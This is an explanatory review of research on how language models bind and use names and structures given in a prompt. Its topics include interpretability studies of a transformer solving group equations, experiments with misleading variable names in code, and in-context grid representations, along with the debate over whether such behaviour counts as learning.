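When a question contains the identity, the model combines two signals. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, such as q and r in `qr=`. The copying head also attends to earlier facts about the identity and lowers the identity's score. If q is the identity, this leaves r with the highest score.

The final attention layer's output at the equals sign differs clearly between questions with and without the identity element, whatever the letters or the group. Todd and colleagues found the direction in which these outputs varied most and added a multiple of it to the output for 5,000 questions without the identity. Neither of the two letters in such a question is ever the correct answer, but after this change the model gave one of them 99.2% of the time, with nearly equal scores for both.

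The researchers could also control which of the two letters the model chose. For a question such as `rs=`, they replaced one fact in the prompt with a false one, such as `rt=t`, which makes r look like the identity. Together with the change to the activations, this led the model to give the wrong answer that follows from the identity rule, the right-hand letter, in 96.1% of cases. When they made the right-hand letter look like the identity instead, the model gave the left-hand letter in 79.6% of cases.

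A false identity fact alone also misled the model into answering with one of the letters in the question. When the researchers moved the activations in the opposite direction, away from the identity questions, the model answered correctly 97.0% of the time.

### Ruling out the other letters

Several heads contribute to cancellation. One places 74% of its attention on the answers of facts that have the same left-hand letter as the question, and lowers the scores of those answers. Another places 57% of its attention on the answers of facts that have the same right-hand letter, and lowers their scores too. These two operations are the second and third steps of the elimination above.

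Todd and colleagues also looked for separate representations of the candidates and the eliminated letters. Here is an invented example of what they tested:

| Prompt | Candidates | Eliminated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | q, r, s, t | q, r, s | t |
| Second | q, r, t, u | q, r, t | u |
| Second, with the first prompt's candidates | q, r, s, t | q, r, t | s |

If the model stores the candidates in their own part of the activations, copying only that part from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer s, which is wrong for both original prompts. The researchers trained a set of directions to have this kind of effect. In the last attention layer, 16 directions, one for each letter in the vocabulary, were enough to produce the predicted answer in 99.9% of test cases. A different set did the same for the eliminated letters when the researchers left out questions with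 the identity. When they included those questions, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, which fits the finding that the model handles them separately.

The researchers trained the directions to change the answer in the desired way, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than a prediction made before any fitting. But the same training failed in most other parts of the model, so the effect depends on where the directions are trained.

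The letters were not completely interchangeable, because *a* was never the identity during training. Classifiers that predicted from the activations whether a letter had been eliminated were right 81% to 87% of the time for the other letters and 77% for *a*. Todd and colleagues suspect that the special treatment of *a* explains its lower accuracy. Every letter had appeared many times in training, so the experiment doesn't test unseen symbols.

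### The order in which the strategies appeared

The model's abrupt improvement on held-out questions came after several other changes. The model first learned where to put equals signs and commas. It then learned which letters belong to the same group and gave them all about the same score. At this stage, it also began to raise the scores of the two letters in the question, which was enough to answer about half of the identity questions correctly.

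The model next learned to copy, first from exact matches and then from reversed facts. After that, accuracy on identity and cancellation questions improved at the same time. Todd and colleagues suggest that these two strategies developed together because each combines a signal the model had already learned with a way to suppress wrong letters. The model learned associative composition last. The order was the same in training runs with different random starting points.

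Greater variety within a prompt helped here too. In one comparison, the model learned the held-out questions most slowly when each training sequence contained only one group. Sequences with more groups repeat fewer facts, so the model can answer fewer questions by copying.

### Groups and other structures the model had never met

There are five groups with eight elements, and training included two of them. Todd and colleagues tested the model on the other three. It was nearly perfect on held-out questions, about as good as on the two familiar groups. If the model had stored one template for each training group, as Swaminathan and colleagues' graph stores one for reversing a list, it should have failed on the three new groups, because their tables are different.

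In one of the new groups, C₂ × C₂ × C₂, every element is its own inverse, so the identity fills the whole diagonal of the table. No training group has such a table, so the model must have used something more general than the training tables. The identity rule and the cancellation law are obvious candidates, since they hold in every group.

The researchers also tried three structures that need not be groups:

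| Structure | What it requires | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semigroup | The operation is associative | Near-perfect with enough facts |
| Quasigroup | Each element appears once in every row and column of the table | At most 50% |
| Magma | Any table is allowed | Near zero |

The result for quasigroups supports the view that the model relies on separate rules. A quasigroup follows the cancellation law but need not have an identity or be associative. On questions where cancellation leaves only one candidate, accuracy rose to nearly 100% at around 50 facts, as it did for groups. On other questions, the model's rules could mislead it. In a group, `rt=t` means that r is the identity, but in a quasigroup r may leave t unchanged and still change every other element. The effect of false identity facts suggests that the model would wrongly treat r as the identity.

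The collapse on magmas is less informative than it looks. If every entry in a table is arbitrary, the other entries provide no information about a missing one, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess. Cancellation makes matters worse because it rules out letters that already appear in the same row or column, and in a random table with eight elements, the missing entry has about an 85% chance of being one of them.

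The model's success on semigroups is harder to explain. A finite semigroup that always obeys the cancellation law is a group, so cancellation can't be reliable in any other finite semigroup. Associativity is the only law that all semigroups share with groups, and the model was weakest on it. Its success may depend on some simpler regularity in the tables, but the causal experiments used groups, so they don't settle this.

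### Facts from the prompt and rules from training

When the model completes `km=m,mm=p,pm=` with k, it gives a fact about these letters that the prompt doesn't contain. The weights can't contain it either, because in another prompt pm might be m or p. The model does more here than in the "blick" example, where it can copy the value from the prompt. Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition, but the model is making an inference about names whose meaning it had to work out.

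The model could learn the rules behind the inference from millions of sequences, because all eleven training groups had an identity and obeyed the cancellation law. One can describe each rule as a template with open slots, such as "if xy = y, then x is the identity". The template is much more general than a table for one group, but the prompt still only determines which letters fill the slots. The errors fit this description. The copying head reversed facts in groups where that isn't valid, and a single false fact could make the model treat an ordinary letter as the identity even though the prompt contained 199 other facts.

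A further test could use C₂ × C₂ × C₂, where xy = z implies xz = y. No training group follows this rule for all its elements. Researchers could show the model many examples of the rule, then give it `xy=z` and ask for `xz=`, with too few other facts about x for the known strategies to work. A model that reliably answered y would have inferred the rule from the prompt. The existing results don't show that models can do this, because cancellation alone may explain the high accuracy on that group.

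### Inference about new names in larger models

Todd and colleagues trained their model only on these equations. Language models also draw conclusions about arbitrary names, and *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish such conclusions from stored knowledge. If a prompt states that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, a model can infer that Leo is taller than Zoe. It can also compare the populations of two countries when the prompt gives no information about them, because it learned about them in training.

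The distance between two items in an order should affect the two tasks in opposite ways. Items that are farther apart are easier to tell apart when the model has stored the order. They are harder to compare when the model has to connect statements in the prompt, because it needs more steps and can make an error at each one. Russin and colleagues found both effects in 15 of 18 language models. Accuracy followed the same pattern in an experiment with 40 people, who learned one order of seven items and then also reasoned about new ones.

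The language models did better on the new relations when they could write out their reasoning, and in 18 of 19 models, more distant pairs required more text. Todd and colleagues' model had to answer immediately after the equals sign. This may be another reason it had trouble with associative composition, which also requires connecting several facts.

The language models had received no special training for the experiment, so networks can connect statements about arbitrary names without being trained specifically to do so. However, "taller than" would have appeared in many of the texts they were trained on, and the models could have learned from these that such comparisons can be chained. Russin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to use the step-by-step method on many other orderings, then tested them with new items.

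## When a name already suggests a meaning

Most names in real programs suggest a meaning. A variable called `total` usually holds a total, whereas "blick" and the letters in Todd and colleagues' equations suggest nothing. If a model only filled the slots of a stored pattern, it would give the same answers whether a variable was called `total` or "blick", because the name doesn't change what the program does.

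### One function under three sets of names

This Python function finds the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

For the list [4, 9, 2], `best` starts at 4, becomes 9, and stays at 9 because 2 is smaller. We can replace the names with neutral or misleading ones:

| Descriptive | Neutral | Misleading |
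|---|---|---|
| `largest` | `func0` | `average` |
| `numbers` | `para0` | `prices` |
| `best` | `var0` | `total` |
| `n` | `var1` | `count` |

With the misleading names, the function looks like this:

```
def average(prices):
    total = prices[0]
    for count in prices:
        if count > total:
            total = count
    return total
```

The function still returns 9 after every `best` becomes `total`, because Python uses a local name only to look up the value attached to it. A reader who relied on the names might answer 5, the average, or 15, the total.

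Computer scientists call programs that differ only in the names of their local variables alpha-equivalent. The new name must replace the old one everywhere and not clash with another name in the function, and the program must not look up variables by their spelling while it runs. Names from outside the function, such as Python's built-in `len`, can't be replaced this way because a new name would no longer refer to the same thing.

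### Early experiments with swapped names

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) changed the meaning of built-in names such as `len` and `print`. One of their prompts begins with `len, print = print, len`, so the correct code after it uses `print` to measure length and `len` to print. They made similar swaps for 1,000 functions from GitHub and compared the probabilities that language models gave to the correct code and to the usual code, which was now wrong. Every model preferred the usual code, and in the OPT and GPT-3 families the larger models preferred it more strongly. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%.

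These models are now old, and the task is harder than handling a renamed local variable because the prompt has to override a meaning that `len` had throughout training. The models may also have seen some of the original functions.

### Face/Off

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the local names in functions using a method they call Face/Off. They gave each function similar names, neutral names such as `var0`, or misleading names from another, randomly chosen function, and checked that the rest of the code's structure stayed the same. They tested models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on four tasks: judging whether a description fits a function, finding the function that fits a description, summarising a function in a sentence, and completing a partly written function.

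The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, except for the search task, which used OpenAI's Text-embedding-3:

| Task | Original names | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a description (% correct) | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search (100 = right function always first) | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summary (overlap with a reference summary) | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
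| Completion (% that pass the tests) | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Misleading names gave the lowest score for every model on every task. Neutral names were less harmful, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's completion score even rose with them, from 86.2% to 89.4%. With misleading names, it fell to 57.5%.

Misleading names could lower a model's score just by removing a useful clue, so Shen and colleagues tested whether they also pulled its answers toward the wrong meaning. They had the models choose between a description of the actual function and a description of the function that had supplied the names. GPT-4o-mini was right 99% of the time with both original and neutral names, but only 76% of the time with misleading ones. GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 52% with misleading names, close to guessing. The summaries also shifted toward the wrong description, though they remained closer to the correct one.

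In one completion task, the original function calculates the average distance of numbers from their mean. With neutral names, GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference, even though the existing line calculated a mean. This is a single example, and the name was a legitimate clue to what the programmer wanted, since the beginning of a function doesn't fully determine how it should continue.

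Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which the surrounding code determines the answer. Three models had to identify a variable's type, such as whole number or list. In `blick = 7`, the variable holds a whole number whatever its name is. Across 317 variables, a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by about 3 points at most, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. This suggests names matter less when the model can read the answer from the code. However, the researchers renamed only one variable at a time, and many of the types were easy to identify, so the smaller effect may partly reflect an easier test.

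### Predicting what a program returns

Predicting a program's output is another task in which the code determines the answer, but here names had a larger effect. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four models on 96 of the more complex solutions to programming contest problems. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading |
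|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The names that hurt accuracy most were long strings of nearly identical characters, which suggest no meaning. Models probably have trouble telling them apart, as with the invented names that began the same way in Lazić and colleagues' experiment. Misleading names did less harm here and hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy. On a second set of 37 programs, the pattern was less consistent.

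Familiar names may also help a model recall an answer it has seen before. Le, Pham and colleagues changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. On the contest problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar decline, but DeepSeek V3 never made this mistake. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the accuracy lost through renaming had come from recalling answers rather than following the code.

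Summaries depended more on names for ordinary software than for the contest problems. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper program from its original names, but otherwise described the code line by line. Without the original names, its average score for summarising ordinary software fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On the contest problems, where variables usually have names of one or two letters anyway, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

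### Newer models and familiar projects

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave variables in short Python functions random names from popular projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, close to what one would expect if the model treated names as slots. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, but it also fell to 79.6% when only the inputs changed, and to 76.2% when the code and inputs stayed the same and the prompt added instructions about types and errors. GPT-5.2's problem was therefore much broader than sensitivity to names.

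Names have more uses in a large project, where a model must find the relevant code before it can change anything. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested models as agents that fix real bugs in well-known Python projects. A translation program showed the agents consistent new names, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, and converted their commands back, so the underlying code was the same. Renaming lowered the share of solved problems more than rewording the task, reordering the code or rewriting parts of it:

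| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |

The agents also needed more steps. With all the changes combined, over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. In one case, an agent reached the same fix as before but took 217 steps instead of 37.

To check whether the changes made the problems inherently harder, Chen and colleagues used 110 problems dated after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% with or without the changes, which suggests that the earlier loss came from removing familiar names rather than from difficulty with the new ones. But 17.3% is only 19 problems. A drop proportional to the one on the older problems would have been four or five problems, so chance could have hidden it.

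### Wrong names beside correct explanations

A model can keep a wrong name even when it describes the variable correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make deliberately scrambled JavaScript readable. One program simulated objects that repel each other, but the names hidden in its scrambled code were `attraction` for the repelling force and `amplification` for damping. The model kept wrong names in all eight baseline runs with this program, and in all five with a second program that finds paths on a map. Of 17 runs with the first program whose output contained a wrong name, 15 also included a comment or explanation that described the operation correctly.

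In nine further runs, the prompt asked the model to verify the names, and in some it also warned that they might be deceptive. The model left both wrong names in the code every time. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, `attraction` appeared in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. The model also corrected wrong names when the code was readable from the start.

The model's comments suggest that the names didn't mislead it about what the code did. Someone who wants to recover the original program might also reasonably want its original names, good or bad, an interpretation Guzmán Lorenzo considers too. The study covers only two programs, and its sole author knew which names were wrong when judging the comments.

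### Is it reasonable to rely on names?

Programmers choose names to tell others what their code does, so a name is usually good evidence. Names are especially useful for summaries and searches, which concern a program's purpose, and for code that depends on functions defined elsewhere. A model that ignored names would often do worse. Shen and colleagues accept this and object only to relying too much on names when they conflict with the code. They found that fine-tuning small models on code with neutral names improved their summaries when names were misleading but made them worse when names were normal.

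This defence is weaker when the task is to predict outputs. Once a reader has followed `average` through the list [4, 9, 2] and reached 9, the name adds no information. However, a model that often makes mistakes when following code may still be more accurate overall if it lets the name influence its guess.

People rely on names too, but the evidence that they make the same mistakes is mixed. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small language models with 50 computer science students on the same 20 functions:

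| Who predicted the output | Original names | Meaningless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Most experienced students | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |

The beginners did about equally badly with meaningless and misleading names, so they may have struggled because they lacked helpful names, not because they believed the misleading ones. The two models, which were the most accurate of the seven tested, did worse only when the names were misleading. The experienced students' improvement is surprising, but with 50 students divided into three groups, it could easily be due to chance.

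### How clean is the slot?

After rebinding, a slot in Swaminathan and colleagues' clone-structured graph emits the new symbol and contains no other information about it. A transformer's slots probably contain more. If the vector at a name combines the word with a binding ID, as Feng and Steinhardt propose, later layers can use the ID to find the right value while also using the word's usual meaning. In the example above, the bindings would lead to 9, but the name `average` could raise the score of 5. None of the renaming experiments traced such a conflict inside a model, so this remains a hypothesis.

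A wrong answer may not mean that the binding failed, because a model can keep a shortcut alongside a systematic method, as Wu and colleagues' small transformer did. Ordinary code encourages shortcuts based on meaning because names like `total` nearly always have the same use, much like the tokens with a fixed role in Li and Webb's experiments. An architecture like Işık and Li's, which treats all names alike, would rule out these shortcuts but lose the information that good names provide.

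There is some evidence that models represent what a variable does largely independently of its name, but it is uncertain how much they rely on this information. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of five open models to recognise eleven uses of variables, such as adding up values or, like `best`, keeping the best value so far. Given one variable with a certain use and one without it, the classifiers ranked the right one higher about 90% of the time. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this figure by less than 2 points, although the other names in the code stayed the same. But when the researchers edited the code so that a variable no longer had its original use, the classifiers still assigned the old use to about 70% of these variables at their usual cut-off. Changing the corresponding activations while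 a model wrote code was also not clearly better than random changes at producing working programs that used variables differently.

Experiments with invented names mostly avoid this problem, because "blick" doesn't suggest an answer that could compete with 7. These experiments are good evidence that a model can bind a name to a value, but weaker evidence that it will follow the code when the name is `average`.

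## Familiar words given a new structure

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave a new structure to words that already have a meaning, whereas Todd and colleagues' equations use meaningless letters. They arranged largely unrelated common nouns, such as "apple" and "sand", on a hidden grid. The model learned the words and their embeddings in training, but the prompt alone determines which words are neighbours.

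### A walk over a hidden grid

One of the grids looks like this:

```
egg    car    bird  apple
opera  plane  milk  house
mango  sun    sand  box
phone  code   math  rock
```

The model receives only a random walk through this layout, not the layout itself. Each word in the walk is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before, as in `apple bird milk sand sun plane opera`. The next word must then be "egg", "plane" or "mango". Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to the valid neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B improved slowly at first and then quickly. Arditi (2026) repeated the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, and accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

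Park and colleagues also looked inside the model by averaging the residual stream for each word over its recent occurrences, which gave them 16 vectors. They used principal component analysis to plot these vectors along the two directions in which the vectors varied most. After a long walk, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid, with "apple" next to "bird" and "house". The same happened with words on a ring and on a honeycomb. For one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the layer 6 plot, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring.

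### Two measures of the grid

Plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy would also be zero if all words had the same vector, so researchers often divide it by the sum of squared distances between all pairs.

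In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) added a second measure, distance correlation. It compares the distance between two words' vectors with the number of steps between the words on the grid, and it is high when words far apart on the grid also have vectors far apart.

The top right corner of the grid is enough to show how both measures work. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. In one model, the vectors match the grid: "bird" is (0, 0), "apple" is (1, 0), "milk" is (0, 1) and "house" is (1, 1). In another, the vectors for "bird" and "milk" are swapped.

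| | Vectors match the grid | "Bird" and "milk" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances between neighbours | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Squared distances between all pairs | 8 | 8 |
| Energy after division | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | −0.5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict the next word.

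They also tested words that already have a strong structure by placing the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions in the activations still showed the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the usual order at first and switched to the new one after enough examples. A word's old relations can remain in the activations beside the new ones. This fits the hypothesis that a variable called `total` keeps some of its usual meaning after the model has bound it to a value.

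### A map, or a record of neighbours?

A model could also trace the grid by copying. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction head that promotes whatever followed "opera" earlier will always promote a valid answer. Park and colleagues considered this possibility and compared the model with an ideal copier, which answers perfectly once it has met the current word before. With n words drawn at random, the chance that a given word has occurred among the first l is:

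1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

With 25 words, a copier that needs one encounter should already be 87% accurate after 50 draws. Llama's accuracy rose in two phases and matched neither this prediction nor the one for a copier that needs two encounters. But this rules out only copiers that work perfectly after one or two encounters, and real induction heads may need more.

Arditi tested the copying explanation directly by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

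| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Copying could explain the grid in the activations too. A previous-token head adds a trace of the preceding word to each position, and in a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaging the activations over many occurrences of "bird" therefore gives "bird" plus a mixture of its neighbours, "apple", "car" and "milk". Arditi imitated this by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this step, the same kind of plot showed a clear grid. In Llama, the grid remained when Arditi switched off the induction heads, but not when he switched off the previous-token heads.

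If this is right, the model may not contain a map at any single position. Each occurrence of "bird" would carry a trace of the word before it, and the map would appear only when researchers average over many occurrences. However, previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, and Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible so late.

Experiments also suggest that the model's predictions depend on the grid-like directions. Ransome removed three of these directions from the activations (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*), and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Park and colleagues shifted the current word's vector to another word's place in the plot. When they did this using three directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new place in 68% of cases,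 compared with 17% without the shift.

The model could produce both results without a map. Induction heads depend on the record of the previous word, so removing part of it should harm copying. A word's place in the plot helps to identify the word, so a shift from "apple" to "phone" may lead the model to copy what followed "phone". Ransome concludes that the grid-like directions are part of how copying works, not just a side effect.

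Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model copies and infers the structure at the same time. They mixed stretches of a grid walk with stretches of a ring walk that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the activations, in separate directions. They think copying alone would have blended the two. They also patched the residual stream at the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this closed 99% of the gap between the two runs. It also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never been next to each other in the ring walk.

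However, those neighbours had very probably appeared next to each other in the 1,400-token grid walk. Induction heads could already have retrieved them by layer 30, so the patch may have transferred a finished answer, as in Kim's experiment with Tim and basketball. Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by averaging the difference between grid and ring runs over many prompts and adding it to new ring runs. This closed 45% of the gap, but it worked much less well for neighbours that the prompt had not shown together. The model seems to represent something general about which structure applies, but it still depends heavily on the pairs in the prompt.

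### Delaying the prediction

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the grid for anything besides continuing a walk. They tested four open models (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion) on grids of 16 and 25 words and on lines of the same lengths. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

In one version of the experiment, the walk was part of the model's own response, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. Only an instruction and a few tokens marking the change of speaker came between the walk and the reply. All four models could reliably continue the walk in the first version but struggled in the second. The two measures were about as good in the second version as in the first, if anything slightly better.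 Longer walks of 1,500 tokens didn't help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models encode the structure but have trouble using it later. Copying offers a more specific explanation. When the model has to reply, the current token is a marker, so an induction head can't just look for an earlier occurrence of it. The model first has to retrieve "opera" from the end of the walk, just as it has to retrieve "blick" from before the closing bracket in `print(blick)`. One would therefore expect this drop from a model that records which words are neighbours but doesn't represent the overall layout.

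### Two steps down

The second experiment requires a rule that copying can't carry out. After the walk, the prompt gives examples such as these, followed by a new word:

| Word in the prompt | Two steps down |
|---|---|
| apple | box |
| bird | sand |
| house | rock |
| plane | ? |

The answer is "code". These two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model has to combine several pairs of neighbours. Lepori and colleagues also tested a rule of one step down and, on the larger grid, a rule of two steps down and one across.

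The models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both one and two steps. This is well above the 6% for guessing among 16 words, but simple shortcuts reach 33%. For one step, a model can choose any neighbour from the walk. For two steps, it can rule out words that the prompt has already used. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, point out that six examples and the question together use 13 of the 16 words, which leaves three to guess from. Lepori and colleagues also gave six examples for this rule, so their 40% is weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

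Learning the rule wasn't the models' only difficulty. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates directly, some models scored over 75% on the same grid with the same kind of examples. Their accuracy varied, but it was usually much higher than after a walk.

### Encoded and usable information

Lepori and colleagues call information in a model's activations "deployable" for a prompt if it helps cause the model's response, and "inert" if researchers can read it out but the model doesn't use it. A classifier or a plot can show that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as activation patching.

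A model can use information for one task but not for another. Ransome's experiment suggests that the grid-like directions help a model continue a walk, while Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that they contribute little to finding the word two steps down. Lepori and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their conclusion rests on the low accuracy and on the finding that when a word such as "apple" appeared again in the examples, its vector reflected the grid less well than during the walk. Arditi's explanation also predicts this difference, because in the examples the token before "apple" is usually part of the formatting rather than a neighbour on the grid.

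Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar difference in simpler tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. In Gemma 3 models, a classifier could identify the task from the activations at tokens throughout the prompt. The researchers then patched activations from prompts with worked examples into prompts without any. This enabled the model to do the task mainly when the activations came from the colon just before an answer. Activations at most other formatting tokens also contained information about which task it was, but patching them didn't reliably enable the model to do it.

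### Models that write out their reasoning

A model that can write before it answers could reconstruct the grid step by step, for instance by listing each word's neighbours. Lepori and colleagues tested four such reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. After walks of 1,500 tokens, several applied the one-step and two-step rules much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

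The two Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule was not the problem. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. A description counted as correct even if it put words in the wrong places. The four models were more accurate, but still not perfect, when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples mapped one position to another.

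Writing out the reasoning also had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally lowered its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. Lepori and colleagues speculate that in those cases Flash relied on its internal representations instead of a faulty written argument.

### Demonstrations on other grids

Newer models can do considerably better, even without written reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier demonstration. The walks had only 48 to 80 words. With 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and six smaller open models also improved.

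Much of the improvement came from ruling out words. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the walk in the final question, which destroys the information about neighbours. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, so they had relied mainly on ruling out words. The three larger commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. They also became more likely to pick the right word from the last three candidates as the number of demonstrations grew, so they must have used the order of the words.

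The demonstrations didn't improve the representation of the grid itself. In the Qwen3 models, a classifier could identify neighbours equally well with and without them. To test whether the demonstrations made the models use the grid more, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that encoded it and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. The difference was larger with 16 demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

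Most of this growth came from the random directions. After the demonstrations, removing them did less damage in all 15 cases, while removing the grid did more damage in only 8 of the 15. Comparing the two is reasonable because demonstrations may make a model more robust in general. But the results suggest that the grid stayed important while other parts of the activations became less so, which is a weaker finding than a clear increase in the grid's use.

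### Is this more than filling a slot?

The prompt `blick = 7` gives the model one link. A walk over the 4-by-4 grid gives it 24 pairs of neighbours, which form a structure it has almost certainly never seen with these words. But if the model only copies, it reuses the induction circuit's general template for each pair. The grid would then exist in the data and the researchers' averages, and a long list of bindings would be enough for the model.

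Finding the word two steps down also requires the model to combine pairs into a relation that the prompt never states for that word. GPT-6.1-Terra's results are the best evidence here that a model can do this without writing out the steps. But it needed many demonstrations, which may have taught it how to use a walk or prompted it to apply a method it had already learned in training.

Knowledge in the weights is usually easier to use. A model that knows the order of the week can say which day comes two days after Monday without first seeing the question answered for other calendars. But a structure doesn't have to be in the weights to be usable, since models did much better when the prompt stated the coordinates than when they had to piece the structure together from scattered pairs of neighbours.

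## Does filling a stored slot count as learning?

After reading `blick = 7`, a model can answer a question that it couldn't have answered before, but its weights are exactly as they were. Some researchers call this learning because the answers improve, and others refuse because the weights don't change. Five criteria recur in the debate, and `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` meets only some of them:

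| Criterion | In the "blick" example |
|---|---|
| Evidence improves performance | Yes. Without the assignment, the model could only guess |
| The improvement extends to different data | Mostly. Other names and values work too, though long lists and similar names cause errors |
| The model acquires a task it had not stored | Probably not. Training data are full of assignments and `print` |
| The change lasts | Only as long as the prompt |
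| Further learning can build on it | A little. A later line such as `dorf = blick + 1` can use the value |

Improving with evidence is a very weak requirement for learning. A text editor's search function also meets it, because it can find `blick = 7` only after someone has typed it. Requiring lasting change is stricter and would exclude a person who remembers a door code just long enough to open the door.

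Definitions of in-context learning don't settle whether filling a stored slot counts as learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) summarises Brown and colleagues' original idea as using knowledge from training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. It prefers a broader definition, the ability of a model "to adapt itself to and learn from a given context", but because this uses the word "learn", it doesn't help decide what counts as learning.

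People who say learning requires lasting change usually mean continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and points out that a language model normally remembers nothing of an earlier conversation. By that standard, a model's use of "blick" within one conversation doesn't count as learning.

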